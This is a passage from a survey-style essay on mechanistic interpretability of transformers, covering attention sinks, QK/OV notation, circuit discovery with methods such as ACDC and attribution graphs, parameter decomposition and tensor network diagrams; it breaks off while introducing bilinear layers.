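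A few months later, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried to run models on endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

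Xiao and colleagues named this effect the "attention sink" and attributed it to softmax. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something, and the first token is available to every later one. If the first token scores 4 and nine others score 0, the first token gets 86% of the attention. If one of the others is a match and scores 8, the match gets 98%. Someone reading a QK matrix one entry at a time could easily miss this, because each weight depends on all the other scores. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that QK entries are not comparable between queries.

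*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. The earliest studies mostly made use of sinks. Studies of how sinks work followed from 2024, and attempts to remove them followed from 2025.

### How sinks form and what they do

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, used the expanded score with biases to find out where GPT-2's sink comes from. The first MLP layer amplifies the vector for position 1, and the result lines up with the query bias after the key matrix has acted on it. They tested this by changing one part of the model at a time and measuring the average attention to the first token in 300 texts:

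| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Skip the MLP layers | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 0.017 |
| Blank out the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |

The 2021 equations set aside query biases, MLP layers and position. This simplification removed one way of building a sink, but sinks could still be observed without it. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models form sinks without query biases, without MLP layers or without any encoding of position. The attention-only models of 2021 are an example.

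Barbero and colleagues give the most developed account of why sinks are useful. They build on Dong and colleagues' proof that repeated attention makes the vectors for different tokens more and more alike, and argue that sinks slow this mixing. They bound the influence of one token on another by a sum over paths, in which each path contributes the product of its attention weights. If every token gives 0.8 of its attention to the sink, a path with two moves between other tokens contributes at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In Gemma 7B, changing one word disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more when the researchers removed the special token at the start of the prompt. The largest Llama 3.1 model gives its start token almost 80% of its attention on a typical prompt. Path expansion therefore helped explain sinks, although it had not led anyone to discover them.

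Some attention sinks carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes heads in image models that use a sink to do nothing from heads that use it to broadcast the same information to many positions. Both produce the same vertical stripe in an attention display, so a researcher can tell them apart only by examining the values. The QK/OV notation is well suited to this because it separates where a head looks from what it writes. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent evidence, from models that handle images and text, that the sink carries global information.

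Engineers can now remove most of the attention sink with a gate that shrinks a head's output when that output isn't useful. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The gate did not work in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters. The result from the larger model supports the softmax explanation. So does *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), which proves that softmax attention needs a sink for certain tasks where a head must act only when a trigger appears.

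### Is the head the right unit?

The sum over heads in the 2021 equations also treats each head as a unit with its own function, but a function can be spread over several heads. Suppose that one head splits its attention equally between "fox" and "hat" and copies both. Another splits its attention equally between "hat" and an attention sink, and writes the negative of what it reads. The "hat" parts cancel, so together the heads copy only "fox", which neither head's attention pattern shows.

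Clark and colleagues found evidence of such spreading in 2019, when they used BERT's attention to guess which word each word depends on grammatically. The best single head was right 34.5% of the time, while a classifier that combined all the heads with information about the words reached 77%. Some of the improvement must come from the word information, but no head did well at grammar as a whole. Elhage and colleagues raised a related worry when they called heads "large", since each has a single attention pattern but can move 64 or more numbers, which is wasteful for a small job such as tracking tense.

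Later researchers tried units smaller than the attention head. In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and estimated that at least 90% of the heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 had several unrelated roles. In 2025 Zhengfu He and colleagues replaced attention layers with a much larger number of simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these were cleaner versions of known types, including induction heads and sinks. This suggests that the original heads were a useful first approximation but too coarse a unit.

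The standard formula already separates the heads, however. It computes a separate softmax for each one, so everything within a head has to share one attention pattern. The QK/OV notation made the heads look more independent by splitting the output matrix into blocks.

### Copy suppression

The OV circuit makes it clear what some heads do. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues showed in 2023 that one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 (counting from zero) mainly stops the model from repeating words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may favour "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score. The researchers called this copy suppression, and it accounted for about 77% of the head's effect.

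An attention display alone would not distinguish a head that copies "love" from one that suppresses it, because both can attend to exactly the same word. In the suppressing head, the OV circuit entries that link a token to itself are strongly negative instead of positive. Elhage and colleagues had already seen heads with large negative OV eigenvalues, but those heads mostly attended to the current token, and the team guessed that they were clearing old information out of the residual stream.

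Researchers needed more than the notation to find this behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already measured how each head affected the scores of names and found that this head lowered the score of the correct one. McDougall and colleagues also had to pass each token through GPT-2's first MLP layer, a component the 2021 circuits left out, before multiplying by the OV matrix. Copy suppression is still good evidence for the effort claim, because the sign of the OV circuit let researchers turn a puzzling experimental result into a general explanation.

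### Difficulty, convenience or notation?

Elhage and colleagues listed nearly all of these omissions themselves, which counts against the exclusion claim. The dates also count against it, because the QK/OV notation was available for only the last 21 months of the period between the first displays of null attention in April 2019 and the paper that named attention sinks in September 2023. People using the ordinary notation had already seen the pattern, measured it and filtered it out, but they had no practical reason to study it until it interfered with compressing models and running them on long texts.

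Even an openly acknowledged omission can influence what other people study. But *Interpretability in the Wild*, published less than a year later, restored position, MLP layers and layer normalization to its description of GPT-2. It kept the sum over heads, which nobody had listed as an omission.

The strongest evidence that notation had an effect comes from how position was encoded. Elhage and colleagues said they chose their unusual encoding partly because it avoided "distorted QK matrices like rotary". The encoding also kept positions out of the residual stream, so their models could not form the second type of induction head, which fetches the position of an earlier token. They acknowledged this limitation in the paper, and it was minor. Avoiding rotary encoding was convenient, but it was convenient because of the notation, since rotary encoding has no single QK matrix.

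## How does the choice of computational graph decide what counts as a circuit?

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computational graph, so researchers have to draw the graph before they can look for a circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that several earlier studies followed. Researchers pick a behaviour and a way to measure it, divide the network into a graph of smaller units, and remove the units and connections that the behaviour doesn't need. The graph has to be faithful to what the network computes, but many different graphs meet this requirement.

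### One small model, three graphs

Suppose an attention-only model has heads A and B in its first layer and heads C and D in its second. The simplest graph has one node per layer:

`input → layer 1 → layer 2 → output`

The graph has three edges, which form a single path from input to output. Cutting any edge breaks that path, so the only circuit that connects the input to the output is the whole model.

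A more detailed graph uses the residual stream, through which every head can read the model's input and the outputs of all heads in earlier layers. The input has five edges, one to each of the four heads and one to the model's output. A and B each have three edges, to C, D and the model's output, and C and D each have one, to the model's output. The graph therefore has 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 edges.

Researchers can also give each head separate inputs for its query, key and value. Eight of the 13 edges end at a head, and each of those becomes three. The other five end at the output and stay as they are, so this graph has 29 edges.

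| Graph | Edges | Subsets of edges | If head A feeds an induction head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node per layer | 3 | 8 | Nothing visible |
| Every direct connection | 13 | 8,192 | Edge from A to C |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 29 | About 537 million | Edge from A to C's key |

The last column matters because the two kinds of induction head, one using K-composition and the other Q-composition, look identical in the 13-edge graph. This supports a limited form of the exclusion claim, since a researcher using that graph can't represent the two kinds as different circuits. But the researcher can switch to the larger graph, which describes the same model.

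Many studies draw direct edges between distant layers, even though the software adds up the residual stream one layer at a time. The practice comes partly from notation, and Conmy and colleagues cite the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues as the reason for it.

For GPT-2, a graph with every direct connection between its 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, input and output has 11,611 edges. Separating the query, key and value inputs raises this to 32,491. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 because they include one extra edge for each of the model's 432 query, key and value steps.

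*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also describes a finer graph, in which every path from input to output has its own branch. The small model has nine such paths, but deeper models have far too many, so the researchers left this graph out of their experiments.

Another option is to use a separate node for each head at each token. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak did this for a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, and found a head that did different jobs at two tokens. Conmy and colleagues later studied the same model with one node per head. This made their search much faster, but they acknowledge that nobody could have inferred the head's two jobs from their results.

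### Attention heads as nodes

The most studied circuit in a language model has attention heads as its nodes. *Interpretability in the Wild* explains how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average gap between the two logits is 3.56. The researchers attributed most of this behavior to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

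They found the heads with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank a lot, the path mattered. They worked backwards from the logits. Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. Four others stop the name movers from attending to "John" and depend on heads that detect the repetition of "John", including two induction heads.

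To test the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values from sentences with unrelated names, and the circuit kept 87% of the original gap. But the circuit was incomplete. When they switched off all the name movers in the full model, other heads took over their function and the gap fell by only 5%. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest discrepancy they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap.

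The choice of nodes limited the explanation. The researchers did not intervene on MLP layers when they searched for the circuit, so it omits MLP layers that it relies on. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

The other limitation is that the graph doesn't show what information the heads pass to each other. The researchers concluded that the main signal was the position of the first "John". People who later used sparse autoencoder features as nodes found that the model instead tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". The two signals are easy to confuse in sentences like these, and a graph whose nodes are whole heads has no separate node for either. Here a finer graph did lead to a different explanation, although it came with a new technique for finding features.

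Finding such circuits by hand took a lot of work, so Conmy and colleagues automated the removal of edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge $w\to v$, it replaces what $w$ sends to $v$ with the value from a different text. If $G$ is the full graph, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the subgraph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

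$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H')-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the subgraph's predictions are from the model's, and the researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$.

One test used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the sentences about Mary and John, it kept nine heads, all from the original 26. That run took eight minutes, partly because the researchers did not separate the query, key and value inputs.

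ACDC missed other parts of the circuit. Some heads lower the score of the correct name, including the copy-suppressing head in layer 10, and ACDC didn't recover them at any threshold when it was set to maximise the gap between the names' scores. Optimising for similar predictions did recover them, but only at a low threshold that also included heads nobody had documented. Conmy and colleagues note that the hand-made circuits probably contained mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect test. ACDC also takes the graph as given, so it can't show that heads are the wrong nodes.

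### Features as nodes

By 2025, researchers at Anthropic were drawing graphs with features as nodes, because whole attention heads and MLP layers tend to play many unrelated roles. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls these attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt.

The researchers first train an extra network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises errors and the number of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about a hundred of which are active at any token.

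Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder changes the model's behaviour. In a smaller 18-layer model, on a test that left out the easiest tokens, the replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original only half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms for the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from that prompt. The result exactly matches the original model's output on that prompt but not on others, so it is not an equivalent reformulation.

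The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. An edge's value is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a fixed weight. Take the simplest case, where one head carries information from feature $s$ at token $j$ to feature $t$ at token $i$:

$$\text{edge}_{s\to t}=a_s\,A_{ij}\,\big(e_t^\top W_{OV}\,d_s\big).$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it writes, $e_t$ is the vector $t$ uses to read the stream, and $A_{ij}$ is the frozen attention weight. If $a_s$ is 2, the attention weight is 0.8 and the bracket is 3, the edge is 4.8. Everything in the formula except $a_s$ is constant for the prompt, so each edge is linear in $a_s$, and the edges into a feature sum to its total input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders and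 transcoders to make the OV and MLP parts of a graph linear.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows three main routes, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route activates features for saying the word's first letter in the right place, and these raise the score of "DAG".

Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. The researchers typically prune the graph to a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains, and then group similar features by hand. Grouping is another choice about what counts as a node. In one of their examples, Haiku completes twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so any node labelled "say during" has to be a group that somebody put together.

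The type of transcoder also affects which circuit researchers find. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a simpler version that has a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the simpler version gave a path through seven successive features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a single prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the simpler one. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the cross-layer graph hid something the simpler graph showed, which was that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the model does work this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

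The researchers checked their graphs with interventions. When they changed a feature, the frozen model and the real one responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers, so the researchers treat a graph as a source of hypotheses that still need testing.

### Why did the head attend there?

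Attribution graphs have a larger gap because they don't explain why a head attended to a particular token. They show what the head moved from that token to another, but the formula for an edge takes the attention weight $A_{ij}$ as a number from a saved run.

Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes their graphs "essentially useless". In one of their examples, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it omits the reason the model attended to that word, which is that it followed "Aunt". The 2021 analysis of induction heads could explain this, and the researchers concede that their method might count as a regression here.

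Another example is a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because of features for the token "B". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

In the older QK/OV notation, the graphs include the OV circuits and leave out the QK circuits. That notation can therefore express exactly what was missing, and the researchers described the gap when they first published, so this is poor support for the exclusion claim. The agenda claim has better support, because Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on behaviours where attention was not the crux, which means the graph did affect which cases they studied. But this is evidence about a method as much as about a notation, since the graph relies on a simplification.

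The repair took four months. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote the stream at each token as a sum of features and multiplied out the attention score:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_f\sum_g a_f\,b_g\,\big(v_f^\top W_{QK}\,v_g\big)+\text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term pairs a feature $f$ at the attending token, with activity $a_f$ and direction $v_f$, and a feature $g$ at the attended token, with activity $b_g$ and direction $v_g$. With a hundred active features at each token, a score has about 10,000 terms, which the researchers sort by size.

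The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. In the earlier graphs, an edge could pass through chains of heads in many layers, and the number of possible chains grew exponentially. The new graphs use features from sparse autoencoders at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. The researchers can split these edges by head, but edges through MLP layers are no longer linear.

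On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to it because it was a name, and in particular the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' attention scores, the model predicted common aunts' names instead. These heads differ from the textbook induction head, which matches identical tokens. With the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads used both methods, since they also matched "Mary" with a feature for "token after Mary".

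On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. The researchers moved this feature to the wrong options and changed the model's answer. They still couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid some of the inputs.

The researchers' most surprising result came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question. Instead, one set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together. When the question said "red", a different set attended to "banana" because the two did not fit. Similar "banana" features fed both answers, and the main difference was which heads carried the information. The earlier graphs added all the heads together, so they could not have shown this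 difference. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were also mostly positive for the first set of heads and mostly negative for the second. Checking their signs is a version of the test that identified induction heads in 2021.

The method only partly closes the original gap. It explains a score, but a head's attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, which the researchers still have to inspect by hand. They also left the effect of position for later work.

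Others have since taken up the problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into readable parts and measures how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread analyses a head that works like an induction head for rhyme. When the model is writing "gleam", the head attends to the end of the line that finished with "dream", partly because of a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line.

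Researchers have also tried replacing attention heads altogether with features. Another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a multitoken transcoder, in which each feature moves between tokens using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns.

### Pieces of the weights as nodes

Since 2025 some researchers have looked for alternatives to heads and features by splitting up the network's weights instead of the vectors that pass through it. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, early that year. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input, and those few make up the circuit for that input.

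The sum alone does not determine the components. A matrix that leaves a vector of two numbers unchanged can be split in many ways, including these:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the only inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the first split is better because each input needs just one piece, while the second split needs both pieces for each input. If the inputs were $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ instead, the second split would be better. The same weights can therefore have different circuits depending on the data the researcher uses.

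Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a version called stochastic parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix into pieces like the four above, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A small additional network learns to predict which pieces are necessary for each input. During training, the method removes random amounts of the other pieces and penalises any change in the output.

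Unlike an attribution graph, the full decomposition is equivalent to the original model if its pieces add up exactly. It also doesn't assume that an attention head is a unit. But both 2025 papers tested their methods mainly on toy models, where the researchers already knew roughly what the right components were.

### The same circuit with different scores

Miller and colleagues checked whether the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* gets similar scores from different reasonable tests, as a good circuit would if the choice of graph didn't matter. They list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit, such as how finely to divide the model and what to put in place of the parts they remove. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

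The original test had removed nodes. Suppose heads A and C both belong to a circuit but the edge between them does not. A test that removes nodes keeps that edge, because it keeps both heads, whereas a test that removes edges cuts it. Miller and colleagues found that cutting edges raised the score from the original 87% to a median well above 100%. By this measure, the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 itself did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because the original researchers had described their circuit in terms of edges, so removing edges tests their hypothesis most closely.

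Replacing the removed parts with values from a single different sentence, rather than an average over many, lowered the score. Removing them at every token, instead of only at the tokens the circuit left out, lowered it too.

The score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. Suppose the gap between the correct and incorrect names is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another in the full model, and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Averaging the gaps first gives a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent.

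Miller and colleagues think that different choices could have led the original researchers to a different circuit, and so to a different algorithm. Their best evidence comes from a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program rather than trained, that computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to a head in the second layer, carries only the position of each letter. Replacing its value with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts. Replacing it with zeros removes the position and breaks the program.

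Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the test. Conmy and colleagues counted it as part of the correct circuit but searched using replacement values from other texts, and ACDC and two rival methods all seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

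Notation only partly determines what counts as a circuit. Whether a researcher removes nodes or edges depends on how they draw the model, but with any graph they must also choose whether to replace the removed parts' outputs with zeros or with values from another text.

### Several circuits in one graph

Fixing the graph does not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tested the two usual strategies of finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and of proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

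Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the standard causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of that network.

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes an imaginary model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will still get a perfect score. The paper therefore also requires a circuit to respond like the full model when the same parts are removed from both, a test that the paper's own circuit did not fully pass.

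Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, so their result doesn't show how many rival explanations a circuit in a large language model would have. But it does undercut the idea that researchers only need to agree on a graph. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. They cite studies in which the heads that carried out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm stayed much the same. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that still cover the same space.

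### When are two interpretations the same?

If one network can have several explanations, researchers need a way to tell whether two of them really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. This lets them compare two models without first working out what either is doing.

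Their method alters parts of a model that don't belong to its circuit, which should leave the model's interpretation unchanged. It then compares the vectors inside the models. If two models share an interpretation, an altered copy of the first should be closer to the second about as often as it is to the original, and if they don't, the copy should nearly always be closer to the original. The method runs this comparison in both directions and gives a score between 0 (different interpretations) and 1 (the same interpretation).

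Sun and Toneva first tested the method on a task with known answers. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count the numbers. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of transformers from the same program scored high, pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The method therefore detected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

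They then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. If the result holds for other tasks, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

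The agreement is less independent than it looks, because Sun and Toneva used those earlier circuits to decide which parts of each model they could safely alter. They also showed that defining equivalence without reference to a level of description leads to pathological results. In their theory, an interpretation therefore always depends on how finely the researcher divides the model.

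## What have tensor network diagrams added to interpretability?

Tensor network diagrams show at least the linear part of the arithmetic that computational graphs leave out. Physicists had used these diagrams for decades before Taylor, a physics PhD student, recommended them to interpretability researchers in 2024.

### From quantum states to GPT-2

Penrose's 1971 notation proved especially useful in many-body physics, where storage is a serious problem. Describing the joint state of 50 qubits takes $2^{50}$ numbers, about a quadrillion. If qubits far apart in a line are only weakly entangled, a physicist can approximate the state with a chain of 50 small arrays, each joined to its neighbours by a wire. With wires of size 10, the chain holds fewer than 10,000 numbers. Physicists call such a chain a matrix product state, and mathematicians call it a tensor train.

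Taylor's ladder of ten arrays joins two such chains of five. If every wire has size 10, starting by multiplying out one side creates an array of 100,000 numbers, while working along the ladder rung by rung never needs an array of more than 1,000. Both orders give the same answer, and the drawing makes it fairly easy to spot the one that needs only small arrays.

Taylor learned the notation from his PhD advisor, Ian McCulloch, who had written about matrix product states. Like Feynman diagrams, it reached new users through someone with training in it. Simon Verret had already drawn some neural networks this way in a 2019 blog post, but Taylor applied the notation to the 2021 results of Elhage and colleagues. With the attention weights frozen, one head looks like this:

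`position—[A]—(x)—[W_V]—[W_O]—stream`

The array $x$ holds one vector per token, so it has one leg for the token's position and another for the 768 numbers in its vector. The attention pattern $A$ connects to the first leg and the OV circuit to the second. A reader can see that only $A$ moves information between tokens, and that the head could transform the information before or after moving it with the same result.

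Taylor's diagram restates what Elhage and colleagues had written as $A\otimes W_{OV}$. Taylor also built a toy induction head by hand and confirmed, on six random vectors repeated three times, that it attends to the right places. The diagram explains the mechanism clearly, but Elhage and colleagues had already found it in trained models in 2021. Taylor recommends the notation mainly for understanding and communicating results, and says this may just be his preference.

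### A matrix and its inverse on a wire

An attention score is a chain of boxes with no loose legs, so it is a single number:

`(x_i)—768—[W_Q]—64—[W_K]—768—(x_j)`

The wire in the middle carries the 64 numbers of a query or key. A plain wire stands for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and any invertible matrix $M$ multiplied by its inverse is also the identity. Both can therefore go on the wire:

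`(x_i)—[W_Q]—[M]—[M⁻¹]—[W_K]—(x_j)`

Now merge $M$ into the box on its left and $M^{-1}$ into the box on its right. In matrix notation,

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j=x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top M)\,(M^{-1}W_K)\,x_j.$$

The query $q$ has become $M^\top q$ and the key $k$ has become $M^{-1}k$, but the score is the same. Suppose that $q=(2,1)$ and $k=(1,3)$, which gives a score of $2\times1+1\times3=5$. With

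$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the new query is $(2,3)$ and the new key is $(-2,3)$, and the score is $-4+9=5$. The first number in the key has changed sign without affecting anything the model does. A researcher who had decided that this number measured, say, how plural a word is would now have to reverse the interpretation. Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ stays fixed.

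Physicists call this gauge freedom. Taylor adds that $M$ can be rectangular, so even the length of a key is partly arbitrary. For example, appending a zero to every key and any finite number to every query would leave the scores unchanged.

Interpretability researchers knew this conclusion before Taylor wrote, since the doubling and rotation that Nanda described are special cases of it. The diagram makes it easier to see that any plain wire between two boxes has the same freedom, including the one between $W_V$ and $W_O$. Rotary encoding restricts this freedom by putting another box on the query-key wire.

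### Where the diagrams stop working

Plain tensor diagrams suit multilinear operations, which are linear in each box separately. Doubling one box doubles the result, and if a box contains a sum, the diagram splits into a sum of diagrams. Softmax breaks both rules. It turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and doubling the scores gives about 0.88 and 0.12. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks the second rule. It turns 3 and −2 into 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but it leaves the sum of 3 and −2 unchanged at 1.

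Taylor's bubbles add such functions to a diagram and fix the order of the steps, but they come with no general rules for moving boxes across a bubble's edge. The trick with $M$ also fails there, because reversing the sign of 2 before a ReLU gives 0, while reversing it afterwards gives −2. This is why a single neuron can have a meaning of its own, unlike a single number in a key.

The problem affects Taylor's version of path expansion. In a two-layer model, the second layer's queries, keys and values can each come from the original input or from the first layer's output, which makes $2^3=8$ combinations. Two more terms skip the second layer, for a total of ten. But softmax acts on a whole row of scores at once, so terms that split the queries or keys don't sum to the layer's actual output, and Taylor concedes that the expansion is "not technically true as written". Elhage and colleagues avoided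 this by expanding the scores before the softmax, where the expansion is exact.

Wang-Maścianica and Khatri (2026), in *Graphical einops*, trace the difficulty to the meaning of two wires drawn side by side. In a tensor diagram, wires of size 3 and 4 together carry 12 numbers, one for each pair of entries, while in a computational graph they carry 7, the entries of both vectors. Copying a vector is a linear step in a computational graph but a nonlinear one in a tensor diagram.

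### Two extensions from 2026

Wang-Maścianica and Khatri try to combine the two readings in their diagrams of operations from Einops, a popular notation and software library for rearranging, repeating and adding up arrays. They draw each axis of an array as a tube around the wires. The tube's upper edge works like a tensor diagram, and the wires inside work like a computational graph.

The main rule for these diagrams is that a function which acts on each number separately can be applied before or after the numbers are rearranged without changing the result. For example, applying ReLU and then transposing a matrix matches transposing first and then applying ReLU. Softmax needs extra rules because each of its outputs depends on several inputs. A mechanical procedure can decide whether two diagrams are equal if they only rearrange, copy or pad arrays and apply functions to single entries. This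 guarantee doesn't extend to diagrams with softmax or sums.

Masks stop a token from attending to certain others. Software usually sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri prove, as their main theorem, that each token could instead attend to all of its own list of permitted tokens, without a mask. For a three-token text in which no token may attend to later ones, the lists are [1], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 3].

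They use the theorem to derive several speedups that engineers already had, such as reusing calculations for prompts that begin the same way. They say the same proof written out in code is long and hard to check. This supports the effort claim, but they mention interpretability only as a speculative future use.

Barbiero applies Penrose's notation to networks designed to be interpretable. A concept bottleneck, for example, converts a model's internal vector into scores for concepts that people have labelled, while a sparse autoencoder's encoder converts it into scores for features that nobody labelled in advance. Barbiero shows that the two use the same tensor operation but are trained differently, and the diagrams don't show the training.

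Barbiero's largest example is Steerling-8B, a language model that routes information through concepts. The diagram of its main parts corresponds to about 30 lines of code, with one attention head standing in for many. Barbiero says it shows at a glance that Steerling is a residual model, as expected of a transformer. Two successive lines subtract the concept vectors from the stream and add them back. As written, these steps cancel, so the concepts have no effect on the output unless someone edits them in between. Barbiero describes both steps but doesn't mention that they cancel.

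Barbiero presents the notation as a design tool, but all the architectures he draws already existed. He warns that diagrams of whole frontier models quickly become unwieldy, and suggests using small tensor diagrams alongside a coarser kind of drawing.

### Changing the network instead

Another way to deal with nonlinear functions is to build networks that avoid the awkward ones. Many current language models have gated MLP layers, which multiply two vectors entry by entry after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function:

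$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx),\qquad g(x)_a=\sum_{j,k}W_{aj}V_{ak}\,x_j x_k.$$

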